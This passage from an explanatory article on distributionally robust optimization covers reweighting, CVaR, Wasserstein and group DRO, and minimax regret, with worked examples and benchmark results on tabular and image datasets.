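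A milder adversary would have to delete the same K features from every example, which better describes dead pixels. Globerson and colleagues found no efficient way to train against it unless there are few enough combinations of features to check one by one. In their experiments K often had to be at least 10, which gives too many combinations to check.

### Reweighting the training data

Deletion is only one kind of damage, and a builder who does not know what kind to expect can instead let U contain every distribution close to the training data. Early work on DRO used sets of all distributions with a given mean and variance, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share both, so such sets always include implausible ones. A set defined by distance has a radius ρ that the builder can adjust. At ρ = 0 the set contains only the training distribution, and worst-case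 training becomes ordinary training.

The distance is often a φ-divergence, which is the average of φ(q/p) over the source distribution, where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives two prominent examples: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with φ(t) = t log t, and the χ²-divergence, with φ(t) = (t − 1)².

The ratio q/p is the importance weight again. As Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, the adversary chooses these weights for the training losses. The weights must be non-negative, average 1, and have an average φ(w) of at most ρ. Within those limits, the adversary makes the weighted loss as high as it can, and the learner minimises that worst-case loss.

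For the χ²-divergence, requiring the average of (w − 1)² to be at most the radius ρ is the same as requiring an effective sample size of at least n/(1 + ρ). In the camera example, the weights for an even split of day and night left an effective sample size of 360 out of 1,000, which corresponds to a radius of 1.78. A builder who chooses that radius is protected against the even split and every other reweighting that is no more extreme, including some that mostly favour mislabelled images. If only the share of night images is in doubt, much of that protection is unnecessary.

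Suppose a model has ten training losses: eight of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 3.0. Their mean is 0.48. With a χ² radius of ρ = 1, the adversary maximises the weighted average loss by giving each small loss a weight of about 0.57, the loss of 1.0 a weight of about 1.59 and the loss of 3.0 a weight of about 3.86. The weighted average is then 1.36. As long as no weight reaches zero, this worst case equals the mean plus √ρ times the standard deviation, here 0.48 + 0.88. Training against a small χ² ball therefore penalises models whose losses vary a lot between examples.

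### From a cap on the weights to CVaR

The builder can also cap each weight directly, so that no example counts more than 1/α times its normal amount:

q(z) / p(z) ≤ 1/α for every case z.

The adversary's best response is then easy to find. It gives the maximum weight to the largest loss, then to the next largest, and so on until the weights add up to n. With α = 0.2 the cap is 5, and the ten weights must sum to 10, so the losses of 3.0 and 1.0 get a weight of 5 each and the rest get nothing. The worst-case risk is (5 × 3.0 + 5 × 1.0) / 10 = 2.0, which is the average of the worst fifth of the losses. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that also has a long history in finance. (Builders can apply CVaR to whole environments as well as to single examples.)

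| α | Cap on each weight | CVaR of the ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.00 |

The cap also means that Q describes a subpopulation of people or cases that makes up at least a share α of the source. If q never exceeds p/α, then p − αq is never negative, so the source can be split into a share α that follows Q and a remainder that follows some other distribution. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) therefore describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α, whose members do not have to be specified.

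Training does not need to sort the losses at every step, because CVaR can also be written as a minimum:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[ (ℓ − η)₊ ] }.

With α = 0.2 and η = 0.5, the two large losses exceed η by 0.5 and 2.5. The average excess over all ten examples is 0.3, so the expression equals 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.0, as before. The builder can minimise this expression over η and the model together, and only examples with a loss above η affect the model's updates.

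Duchi and Namkoong show the effect of minimising CVaR when the data contain hidden groups. Suppose 90 per cent of measurements scatter around 0 and 10 per cent around 10, with the same spread, and the task is to choose one number close to all of them. Minimising the average squared error gives 1. Minimising CVaR, which requires no group labels, gives a number that approaches 5 as α falls towards zero, and 5 is the best answer for whichever group fares worse.

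The same behaviour can do harm, because CVaR treats a handful of typing errors much as it treats a small minority. Hu and colleagues warn that this kind of DRO can be extremely sensitive to outliers in regression. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) describe an opposite method for data that are already contaminated. It trains for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst, and so gives less weight to examples that fit badly.

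### Why reweighting may leave a classifier unchanged

Hu and colleagues found a more basic problem in classification with the 0-or-1 loss, where the adversary doesn't change which model is best. The adversary can raise this loss only by moving weight from right answers to errors. If it can multiply an example's weight by at most 1/α, a model with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of e/α, or 100 per cent if e is larger than α. At α = 0.2, error rates of 4 and 6 per cent become 20 and 30 per cent, so the model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error. They prove the same for φ-divergences in general, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100 per cent.

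Builders usually train with a smoother loss, which grows with the size of the mistake. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that any solution of divergence-based DRO is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more. DRO may therefore lower the worst-case smooth loss without making the classifier's decisions more robust.

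A builder who cares about error rates should not expect a larger radius, by itself, to produce a more robust classifier. One proposed explanation is that this is partly because the adversary can reweight every example separately, and the suggested remedy is to add assumptions about the structure of the shift. When training uses a smooth loss, a model class that cannot fit the data well may still behave differently under the average-case and worst-case objectives.

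### The statistical price

A worst-case objective is also harder to estimate than an average. Duchi and Namkoong measure how much harder for a family of divergences in which φ(t) grows like t^k when t is large. A smaller k makes very large weights cheaper for the adversary, so the candidate set grows. With k* = k/(k − 1), the worst-case risk can be written as

min over η of { c × ( E[ (ℓ − η)₊^k* ] )^(1/k*) + η },

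where c depends on k and ρ. When k is close to 1, k* is large, and the formula depends on a high power of the largest losses.

For bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the trained model's worst-case risk approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), apart from a logarithmic factor.

| k | k* | Rate | Data needed to cut the gap tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
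| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as much |

They also prove that no method can beat these rates for every distribution, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a loss that is almost always zero but large in rare cases. A strong adversary can give those cases enough weight to dominate the risk, but a training set of ordinary size may contain none of them.

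The slow rates apply to the hardest distributions for each sample size. For one fixed distribution, Duchi and Namkoong recover the usual n^(−1/2) rate under conditions that include a smooth objective with a unique solution. Even then, the estimate can be noticeably noisier in practice. With a thousand losses, for example, CVaR at α = 0.01 is estimated from only the ten largest.

They consider the lack of guidance on choosing φ and ρ the most important limitation of their method, and offer two rules of thumb. One is to sort the training data by label value into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and keep the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune on a small dataset from a subpopulation known to be difficult. In a simulation, 100 cases from a moderately unusual group were enough to find settings that worked well for a much rarer group absent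 from the training data, with little loss of average performance. As with the 14 deleted words, choosing how much robustness to train for required some data about plausible shifts.

### Moving the training data

An adversary that only reweights examples cannot produce inputs missing from the training data, such as snowy streets, and neither can importance weighting. An adversary limited by Wasserstein distance can, because it is allowed to move examples to new places. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary could move every example by 0.1, or one example in ten by 1.

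Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed radius with a price γ on movement. For each training example zᵢ, the adversary looks for a changed example z that maximises

ℓ(f, z) − γ × cost(z, zᵢ),

and the learner then updates the model on z instead of zᵢ. A high price keeps the changes small. For smooth losses, Sinha and colleagues prove that this gives moderate robustness at little extra computational or statistical cost compared with ordinary training.

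Linear regression shows more directly what the model gains. Hanselle and colleagues show that for a small radius ρ, Wasserstein DRO adds roughly

2ρ × ‖β‖ × (average size of the residuals)

to the mean squared error, where β contains the coefficients and a residual is the difference between a label and its prediction. The penalty favours small coefficients, since these limit how far a small change in the input can move the prediction. Many builders already penalise large coefficients to prevent overfitting, and for them this kind of worst-case training will look familiar.

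Larger radii are more difficult. Duchi and Namkoong note that Wasserstein problems have convenient reformulations only in restricted cases and are still computationally demanding. The builder must also choose a sensible measure of distance. Snow changes many pixels at once, so a ball measured in pixels that is wide enough to include snowy streets will also include many images no camera would take.

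### Mixtures of known groups

Groups are one way to rule out such implausible cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), the builder divides the training data into m groups with distributions P₁, …, Pₘ, and the candidate set contains every mixture of them:

Q = q₁P₁ + … + qₘPₘ, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

The builder chooses groups that reflect what they suspect could go wrong. Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a model can label most images correctly by using the background. Splitting the images by bird and background gives four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. The model needs group labels only during training.

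No mixture has a higher risk than the worst single group, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks. If three groups have risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the third. Minimising the worst case over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the largest of the m groups' risks. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) prove in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the same holds for regret.

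A direct approach would find the worst group at each step and train only on that one. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind could be unstable. Theirs shifts the weights gradually:

1. Start with a model and a weight q for each group.
2. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
3. Compute the model's loss on the example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is a step size.
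4. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, using a normal gradient step multiplied by q_g.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose three groups start with weights of 1/3, have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and η_q is 0.5. If the algorithm draws each group once and the losses barely change, the weights become about 0.22, 0.25 and 0.53. After ten such rounds, the third group would have more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight rises, until another group has the highest loss.

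If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which means roughly that it has a single valley, the worst-group loss of the average of the models from all T training steps approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T. The bound on the remaining gap grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so the guarantee is much weaker with hundreds of groups. It does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex. The method adds less than 5 per cent to the running time of ordinary training.

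In the convex case, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the robust model also minimises the average loss under some fixed mixture in the set. This is similar to Wald's result about least favourable probabilities. It suggests training with fixed weights instead of solving the game, but finding the right weights is just as hard, and without convexity they may not exist. Suppose there are two groups and three available models with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The worst-case rule picks the third model, but for any fixed weights, one of the other two has an average loss of at most 0.5, so no weighting selects the third. Giving small groups more weight in proportion to their rarity is a reasonable shortcut, but it can overemphasise a rare group at the expense of the others.

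Builders can also apply the group weights by changing how often they draw examples from each group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) compares the two options for training that protects personal data. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the data, its current weight is 0.4, and each step uses 100 examples. Random sampling would include about one example from the group and multiply its effect by 40. Sampling according to the weights would include 40 examples, each with normal effect, which makes the update much less noisy. The method also works without gradient steps. Freni and colleagues adapt random forests, which average many decision trees, by adjusting the values the trees predict to reduce the largest risk over the environments.

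With large neural networks, group DRO has the same problem as importance weighting, because reweighting the losses changes almost nothing once a network fits every training example. To prevent such a fit, Sagawa and colleagues penalise large parameters much more than usual or stop training early. They also add C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, a group of 56 images gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. Training therefore pushes the small group's loss lower, which allows for the larger gap likely between its training and test losses.

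## What does worst-case training cost, and when does it pay?

A model trained for the worst case usually loses some accuracy in more likely environments. How much it loses, and whether it gains anything in return, depends mostly on the candidate set. In experiments on tabular data, sets that let an adversary reweight single examples have lowered accuracy and seldom helped the groups with the most errors much. Sets built from groups have often raised the worst group's accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

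### Where the pessimism comes from

The most direct cause is a candidate set that includes environments that will never occur. The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so one implausible environment can decide which model it picks. In the earlier example with three models, the rule picked model R because of environment C. Without C, the highest errors are 12 per cent for G, 10 for M and 15 for R, so the rule would pick M. If C never happens, including it raises the error from 8 to 15 per cent in A and from 10 to 15 per cent in B.

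Sets defined by a distance contain many implausible environments. For example, the χ² ball around the street images includes a target made up largely of whichever images the model gets wrong, whether taken by day or night. The adversary picks that mixture, even though no camera will ever record it.

Mislabelled examples make this worse, because a good model has a very high loss on them. Suppose a training set has 950 easy images, 30 images from a rare group and 20 images with the wrong label. The model gives the true label a probability of 99 per cent on the easy and mislabelled images, and 50 per cent on the rare group. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, it is 0.01 on each easy image, 0.69 on each rare one and 4.61 on each mislabelled one. CVaR at α = 0.05 averages the worst 50 losses:

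(20 × 4.61 + 30 × 0.69) / 50 = 2.26.

The mislabelled images account for 82 per cent of this. Lowering the model's confidence from 99 to 90 per cent is enough to cut CVaR to 1.34, without any improvement on the rare group. It also raises the average loss from 0.12 to 0.17.

Thin data lead to similarly timid predictions. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, consider a covariate shift and let the adversary choose the labels instead of the inputs. The adversary may pick any relation between inputs and labels that reproduces certain averages in the source data. With two labels, the best reply is a logistic model that divides its usual score by the importance weight:

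log-odds(x) = score(x) × p(x) / q(x).

A score of 3 means 95 per cent confidence where source and target are equally dense. The same score gives 65 per cent for night images with a weight of 5, and 51 per cent for those with a weight of 50. That caution makes sense if labels at night might bear no relation to labels by day. But a pedestrian under a street lamp still looks a lot like a pedestrian by day, and a model whose confidence falls close to 50 per cent makes almost no use of that similarity.

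### Results on tabular data

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 found little benefit from worst-case training on tabular data. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations in all. They split each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex. Ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost, trained only for average performance, matched or beat DRO and group DRO on worst-group accuracy. Two other methods did slightly better than trees on one dataset each, but neither difference was statistically significant.

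The trees also took far less compute to train. On the largest dataset, with almost 500,000 people, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a single processor, while 3,250 runs of χ²-DRO took 58 GPU-days. Robust networks that Gardner and colleagues selected for low CVaR often had much lower worst-group accuracy than the same kind of network selected for accuracy, so low loss on the hardest examples evidently did not guarantee good results for the worst-off group.

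These comparisons change both the model and the training objective, because DRO needs a model that can be trained by gradient steps, which decision trees cannot be. They show that trees were the better choice for these tables, but not that the worst-case objective made the networks worse.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks with real shifts, such as new schools, regions or types of hospital admission. The best boosted-tree model lost between 1 and 34 percentage points of accuracy after the shift, but no method consistently beat boosted trees. Several robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, mostly because they were less accurate on the source data.

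TableShift's design put worst-case methods at a disadvantage in two ways. Gardner and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out source data, which favours settings close to ordinary training. They also tested on domains absent from the training data. Group DRO protects a model against every mixture of the training domains, but a new domain could fall outside those mixtures.

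Group-based methods did much better in a larger comparison from October 2026. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, used five datasets, covering census incomes, a bank's marketing calls, credit-card defaults, online shopping sessions and taxi rides. For each dataset, they took three or four binary attributes, such as sex, and paired each one with the label to form four groups. In the table, mean accuracy gives the four groups equal weight, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. Both are percentages averaged over attributes and datasets.

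| Method | Groups used in training | Mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | None | 72.14 | 44.67 |
| XGBoost | None | 72.88 | 46.03 |
| CVaR-DRO | None | 69.10 | 45.62 |
| χ²-DRO | None | 70.00 | 47.82 |
| KL-DRO | None | 69.03 | 43.22 |
| TabICL | None | 73.56 | 47.52 |
| EXAONE | None | 73.72 | 47.68 |
| TabPFN-3 | None | 73.75 | 47.94 |
| TabFM | None | 74.15 | 48.46 |
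| Causilo | None | 73.95 | 48.57 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | None | 74.39 | 49.26 |
| TabPFN-3 with group DRO | Estimated | 79.31 | 72.57 |
| Neural network with group DRO | True | 76.48 | 71.79 |
| TabPFN-3 with group DRO | True | 79.26 | 73.66 |

The models from TabICL to TabPFN-3.5 are tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many other tables. They read the labelled training rows as context and predict new rows without further training. All of them beat XGBoost on both measures, and TabPFN-3.5 also beat every DRO method that doesn't use groups. A better general-purpose model therefore helped the worst group more than adversarial reweighting of examples did, though its predictions for that group were still right only about half the time.

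Kim and colleagues took the scores for these DRO methods from an earlier study by Tong and colleagues, so the ordinary neural network is probably a fairer comparison than XGBoost. Compared with that network, χ²-DRO had 2.1 points lower mean accuracy and 3.2 points higher worst-group accuracy. The gain is modest at best, because the standard deviation of χ²-DRO's worst-group score averaged 2.4 points, with three runs per dataset. KL-DRO scored lower than the network on both measures, and its worst-group accuracy was very unstable on the taxi data, with a standard deviation of almost 24 points.

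### What groups add to the candidate set

The clearest evidence about the candidate set comes from a test in which Kim and colleagues trained the same model with different objectives. They froze TabPFN-3 except for a network of 8,320 parameters, 0.016 per cent of the total, which adjusts the attention weights from a new row to each labelled row. They then trained only that network. One objective was χ²-DRO, in which a parameter α sets the radius. At α = 1 it is ordinary training, and smaller values let the adversary concentrate its weight on fewer rows.

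| α | Smallest effective sample, as a share of the data | Mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73.34 | 47.34 |
| 0.6 | 53% | 73.16 | 47.19 |
| 0.4 | 18% | 69.65 | 37.75 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 69.49 | 37.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 69.43 | 37.14 |

Widening the candidate set lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 points. On income data from three US states, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.26 to 60.08 per cent. Group DRO, training the same 8,320 parameters, raised worst-group accuracy on the five datasets from 47.34 to 72.57 per cent. Some of that gain may come from choosing when to stop training, because the group DRO runs kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. But the 35-point difference between the two worst-case objectives on the same network is hard to explain unless the candidate set also contributed.

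The 72.57 per cent result used guessed groups. Kim and colleagues computed TabPFN-3's internal representation of each training row and, within each label, clustered rows with similar representations. They chose the number of clusters using a standard measure of cluster quality, which gave two per label every time. Using the true groups instead raised the result by only about one point on the five datasets.

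Finer groups did worse. With two, four, six and eight clusters per label, worst-group accuracy was 72.6, 68.4, 63.9 and 61.4 per cent. Smaller clusters leave fewer rows from which to estimate each group's loss, and some of them may be groups that matter to nobody. (On the income data from three states, the number of clusters made little difference.)

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, the small network learned a single change that shifted attention to more relevant training rows for minority cases but to less relevant ones for majority cases. The training data had two majority groups of 45 per cent each and two minority groups of 5 per cent each. After group DRO, the share of attention that the typical minority case gave to training rows from its own group rose from 23 to 56 per cent. For majority cases, the share fell from 97 to 64 per cent.

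*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap between plain and group DRO. The task is to use census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The data cover 47,621 people, divided into six groups by race (white, black or other) and income. Two of the high-income groups each contain about 1 per cent of the people. The training sets have equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test sets keep the natural proportions. The results are averages over ten runs.

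| Method | Mean over groups | Worst group | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Plain DRO | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Group DRO | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

Plain DRO here means the Wasserstein method of Sinha and colleagues, which penalizes the adversary for moving each example. Konti and colleagues attribute its failure to building one set of candidate distributions around the pooled data, where the large groups dominate. Even if the adversary changes every record slightly, the small groups remain a small share of the data.

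Group DRO's 48-point advantage is partly due to a weak baseline. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would score 0.50 on average and 0 in the worst group, with a gap of 1 between the best and worst groups, and both ERM and plain DRO come close to that. On the same census data, though with different groups, Kim and colleagues' ordinary network reached 45 per cent in the worst group and group DRO reached 74 per cent, a smaller advantage of 29 points.

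### How much the gain is worth

Group DRO had no advantage over trees in the 2022 study but a large one in the 2026 study, probably because the two studies defined their groups differently. The 2022 study used groups such as black women, while the 2026 study included the label in its groups, such as women with high incomes. When about 85 per cent of shopping sessions end without a purchase, a model can do well in every group of shoppers by favouring "no purchase", but it will then miss many of the purchases. Those misses show up only when the groups include the label.

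Mean accuracy over such groups can also hide a loss of accuracy over all sessions. Suppose one model is right about 97 per cent of the sessions without a purchase and 60 per cent of those with one, while another is right about 86 per cent of each. The second has the higher mean over groups, at 86 per cent against 78.5 for the first. But if purchases make up 15 per cent of sessions, the second is right about 86 per cent of all sessions and the first about 91.5. So group DRO's higher mean scores on the tabular data don't rule out a loss of overall accuracy.

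Image benchmarks show more directly how much average accuracy is lost, because their average weights the groups as in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) gives figures for Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs; the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare.

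| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.3 | 62.6 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.9 | 47.7 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 92.6 | 89.3 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO's average accuracy is 4.6 points lower than ERM's, but its accuracy is at least 28 points higher on the group where ERM does worst. Suppose the target consists of the training mixture, with weight 1 − s, and extra examples from that group, with weight s. The two methods are equally accurate when 28s = 4.6(1 − s), so group DRO is more accurate once s exceeds about 14 per cent. On CelebA, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent. Those are fairly small shifts, and builders have a good reason to use group DRO if they consider such shifts likely.

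A formula in Kim and colleagues shows what determines how much is at stake when only the proportions of the groups change. For any fixed model,

change in risk ≤ (share of cases that moves between groups) × (highest group risk − lowest group risk).

In the street-camera example, a share of 0.4 moves from day to night and the two error rates differ by 16 points, so the overall error rate rises by 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points. Such a shift has little effect on a model with nearly equal risks in all groups. The gap between groups tends to grow as the training data become more lopsided. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, when the majority groups made up 90 per cent of the training data, TabPFN-3 scored about 66 per cent on average but only 31 per cent in the worst group.

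### Cheaper ways to use group labels

Builders who have group labels can often get most of the benefit of worst-case training without an adversary. The simplest way is to rebalance the data so that each group counts equally. For TabICL, this means using a group-balanced set of labelled rows as the model's context. In tests by Kim and colleagues, this raised mean accuracy from 73.56 to 80.05 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 47.52 to 72.00 per cent, without changing the model's parameters. Group DRO on a neural network reached 76.48 per cent mean accuracy and 71.79 per cent worst-group accuracy.

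On the state income data, the two approaches were also close. When the model stayed in one state, worst-group accuracy was 76.1 per cent with a balanced context and 78.0 with group DRO. When it moved to another state, the figures were 76.2 and 76.0.

Last-layer retraining is a popular shortcut for image and text networks. The builder trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its final layer with a new one fitted on held-out data, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. It works because ordinary training often teaches a network to recognise the bird as well as the background, but the final layer relies too much on the background. If the held-out data contain equal numbers from each group, the background no longer helps predict the label.

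Jo and colleagues found that balanced last-layer retraining reached 90.2 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, almost the same as group DRO, while average accuracy stayed at 97.0 per cent. It did less well on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 80.7 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for group DRO.

Earlier work had suggested that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that ordinary training shrinks a network's representations of each class towards a single point dominated by the majority group, and that fresh data undo the damage. Their experiments did not support this. The shrinkage did not seem to occur within the usual length of training, and the new final layer approached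 the solution required by their theory extremely slowly.

Group balance was the better explanation. Retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out data was better balanced. Hill and colleagues also found that two variants that do not require group labels rebalanced the groups indirectly. One equalises the classes. The other adjusts for class size and gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 30 times the weight of one with p = 0.95.

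That second variant, like the adversary in χ²-DRO, favours examples with high losses, so its success on images needs explaining. Results from a method called "just train twice" may help explain it. The method trains a model, gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong, and trains again. According to Jo and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 62.6 per cent to 83.8 on Waterbirds and from 47.7 to 81.5 on CelebA. On the five tabular datasets it reached 47.2 per cent, compared with 44.7 for an ordinary network.

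A likely reason is that errors have different causes in the two settings. A network that relies on backgrounds will mostly misclassify birds in unusual places, so its errors are a fairly good guide to the neglected groups. In census records, two people with the same age, job and education may have very different incomes, and no model can predict that difference from the records, so putting extra weight on those errors mostly adds noise.

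Rebalancing by class alone barely improved worst-group accuracy on the tabular data. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN-3 with more weight on the rarer label, it was 48.4 per cent, compared with 48.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Either the attributes matter as well as the labels, or the fine-tuning was too light to change the model much.

### When the set misses the shift

Group DRO and rebalancing both assume that each group will look the same in the target as it did in training. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when it does not. For CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, but those in the test data did. For a set of coloured digits, they rotated the minority group's images by 90 degrees at test time. No mixture of the CelebA training groups contains a blond man with glasses, so that target lies outside group DRO's candidate set.

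| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, shifted | Digits, original | Digits, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| Progressive data expansion | 91.0 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 28.0 |
| Wider set around each group | 90.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

Progressive data expansion, which starts with a balanced subset and adds more data in stages, had the best worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA test, but that accuracy fell by 34.7 percentage points after the shift. Average accuracy fell only from 92.0 to 91.6 per cent, because blond men make up about 1 per cent of the data, so a builder who monitored only the average would have missed the failure.

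The last row in the table shows the remedy Jo and colleagues propose. They keep every mixture of the groups in the candidate set but also let the adversary move each example within its group. The adversary moves examples in the network's internal representation, where a short distance is more likely to correspond to a meaningful change than a short distance in pixels. The allowed distance is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the group, so examples from a group of 100 can move ten times as far as examples from a group of 10,000. Small groups get more protection because their training examples are a less reliable guide to the rest of the group.

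Training against this wider set did about as well as group DRO, or slightly better, on the original tests, whereas widening the χ² set on tabular data lowered the worst-group score by 10 points. The kind of environment added to the set evidently matters more than the number. Even with the wider set, the score on CelebA fell 18 points after the shift. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, because blond men with glasses might be harder for any model to classify, but the experiment has no model trained on them for comparison.

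On Waterbirds, a known labelling mistake hid the drop in accuracy caused by the shift. Jo and colleagues trained on waterfowl against land backgrounds and tested on seabirds, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6 to 91.7 per cent. But the original data count three species of land bird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, accuracy without the shift was 94.1 per cent, so the shift lowered it by about 2 points. Wrong labels can evidently distort measurements of worst-group accuracy as well as worst-case training.

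The census experiment gives similar results for a change in education. Konti and colleagues combined group DRO with a Wasserstein set around each group, which raised worst-group accuracy from 0.56 to 0.61. They then varied the share of more educated people in the test data from 10 to 90 per cent. Across these tests, worst-group accuracy was about 0.40 to 0.45 for group DRO and 0.60 to 0.63 for the combined method.

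A candidate set can also fail because its groups are wrong. On income data from Massachusetts, TabPFN-3 had a worst-group accuracy of 77.0 per cent, only 6 points below its mean. Group DRO reduced this to 70.9 per cent with estimated groups but raised it to 79.3 with the true groups. When the model moved from Massachusetts to Michigan, group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9 to 66.4 per cent with estimated groups and raised it to 76.4 with the true ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that the estimated groups, which came from clustering, did not match the groups used in the test. Their method chose and evaluated its settings on the same clusters, so a builder without the true group labels could not have detected the problem from its validation scores.

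## Does minimising regret make worst-case training less pessimistic?

Even with the right groups, worst-case training can concentrate on an environment where hardly any improvement is possible. Suppose one hospital's scanner is so old that the best available model misreads 30 per cent of its scans, while the best model for a second hospital misreads only 5 per cent. A builder's model has error rates of 31 and 25 per cent. Under the worst-case rule, the builder tries to lower the first hospital's rate, although it can fall by only 1 point and the second hospital's could fall by 20. Under Savage's regret rule, the builder compares these possible reductions and so works on the second hospital. Minimising regret makes training less pessimistic when environments differ in difficulty, but the builder has to know the lowest achievable error rate in each one.

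Such differences can come from missing information as well as noise. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) consider two groups of patients from the same population, one of which has had extra medical tests. They prove that the lowest achievable risk is no higher for the group with extra tests than for the other, as long as the model can ignore those tests.

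### A worked example

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, turned the regret rule into a general training method. Their motivating example has no inputs at all. An outcome z is either 0 or 1, and its mean μ lies somewhere between 1/2 and 1. The builder has to choose one prediction f between 0 and 1, with squared loss (f − z)². Since z equals 1 with probability μ, the risk is

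R(f, μ) = μ(f − 1)² + (1 − μ)f² = f² − 2μf + μ = (f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The last term, μ(1 − μ), is the variance of the outcome, and no choice of f can reduce it. It is 1/4 at μ = 1/2, where the outcome is a coin toss, and zero at μ = 1. A builder who knew μ would choose f = μ, so the regret is

Regret(f, μ) = (f − μ)².

The risk equals f² + μ(1 − 2f), which is a straight line in μ for a fixed f, so the highest risk is always at one end of the range. If f is below 1/2, the worst mean is μ = 1 and the risk is (1 − f)², which is more than 1/4. If f is above 1/2, the worst mean is μ = 1/2 and the risk is (f − 1/2)² + 1/4, which is also more than 1/4. At f = 1/2 the risk is exactly 1/4 whatever μ is, so 1/2 is the worst-case choice. That prediction has no regret if the outcome is a coin toss, but if the outcome is always 1 its regret is (1/2 − 1)² = 1/4.

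The regret (f − μ)² is largest at whichever end of the range is farther from f. The midpoint, 3/4, is 1/4 from both ends, so its highest regret is 1/16. Any other choice is farther from one end and has a higher maximum regret, so 3/4 is the minimax-regret choice.

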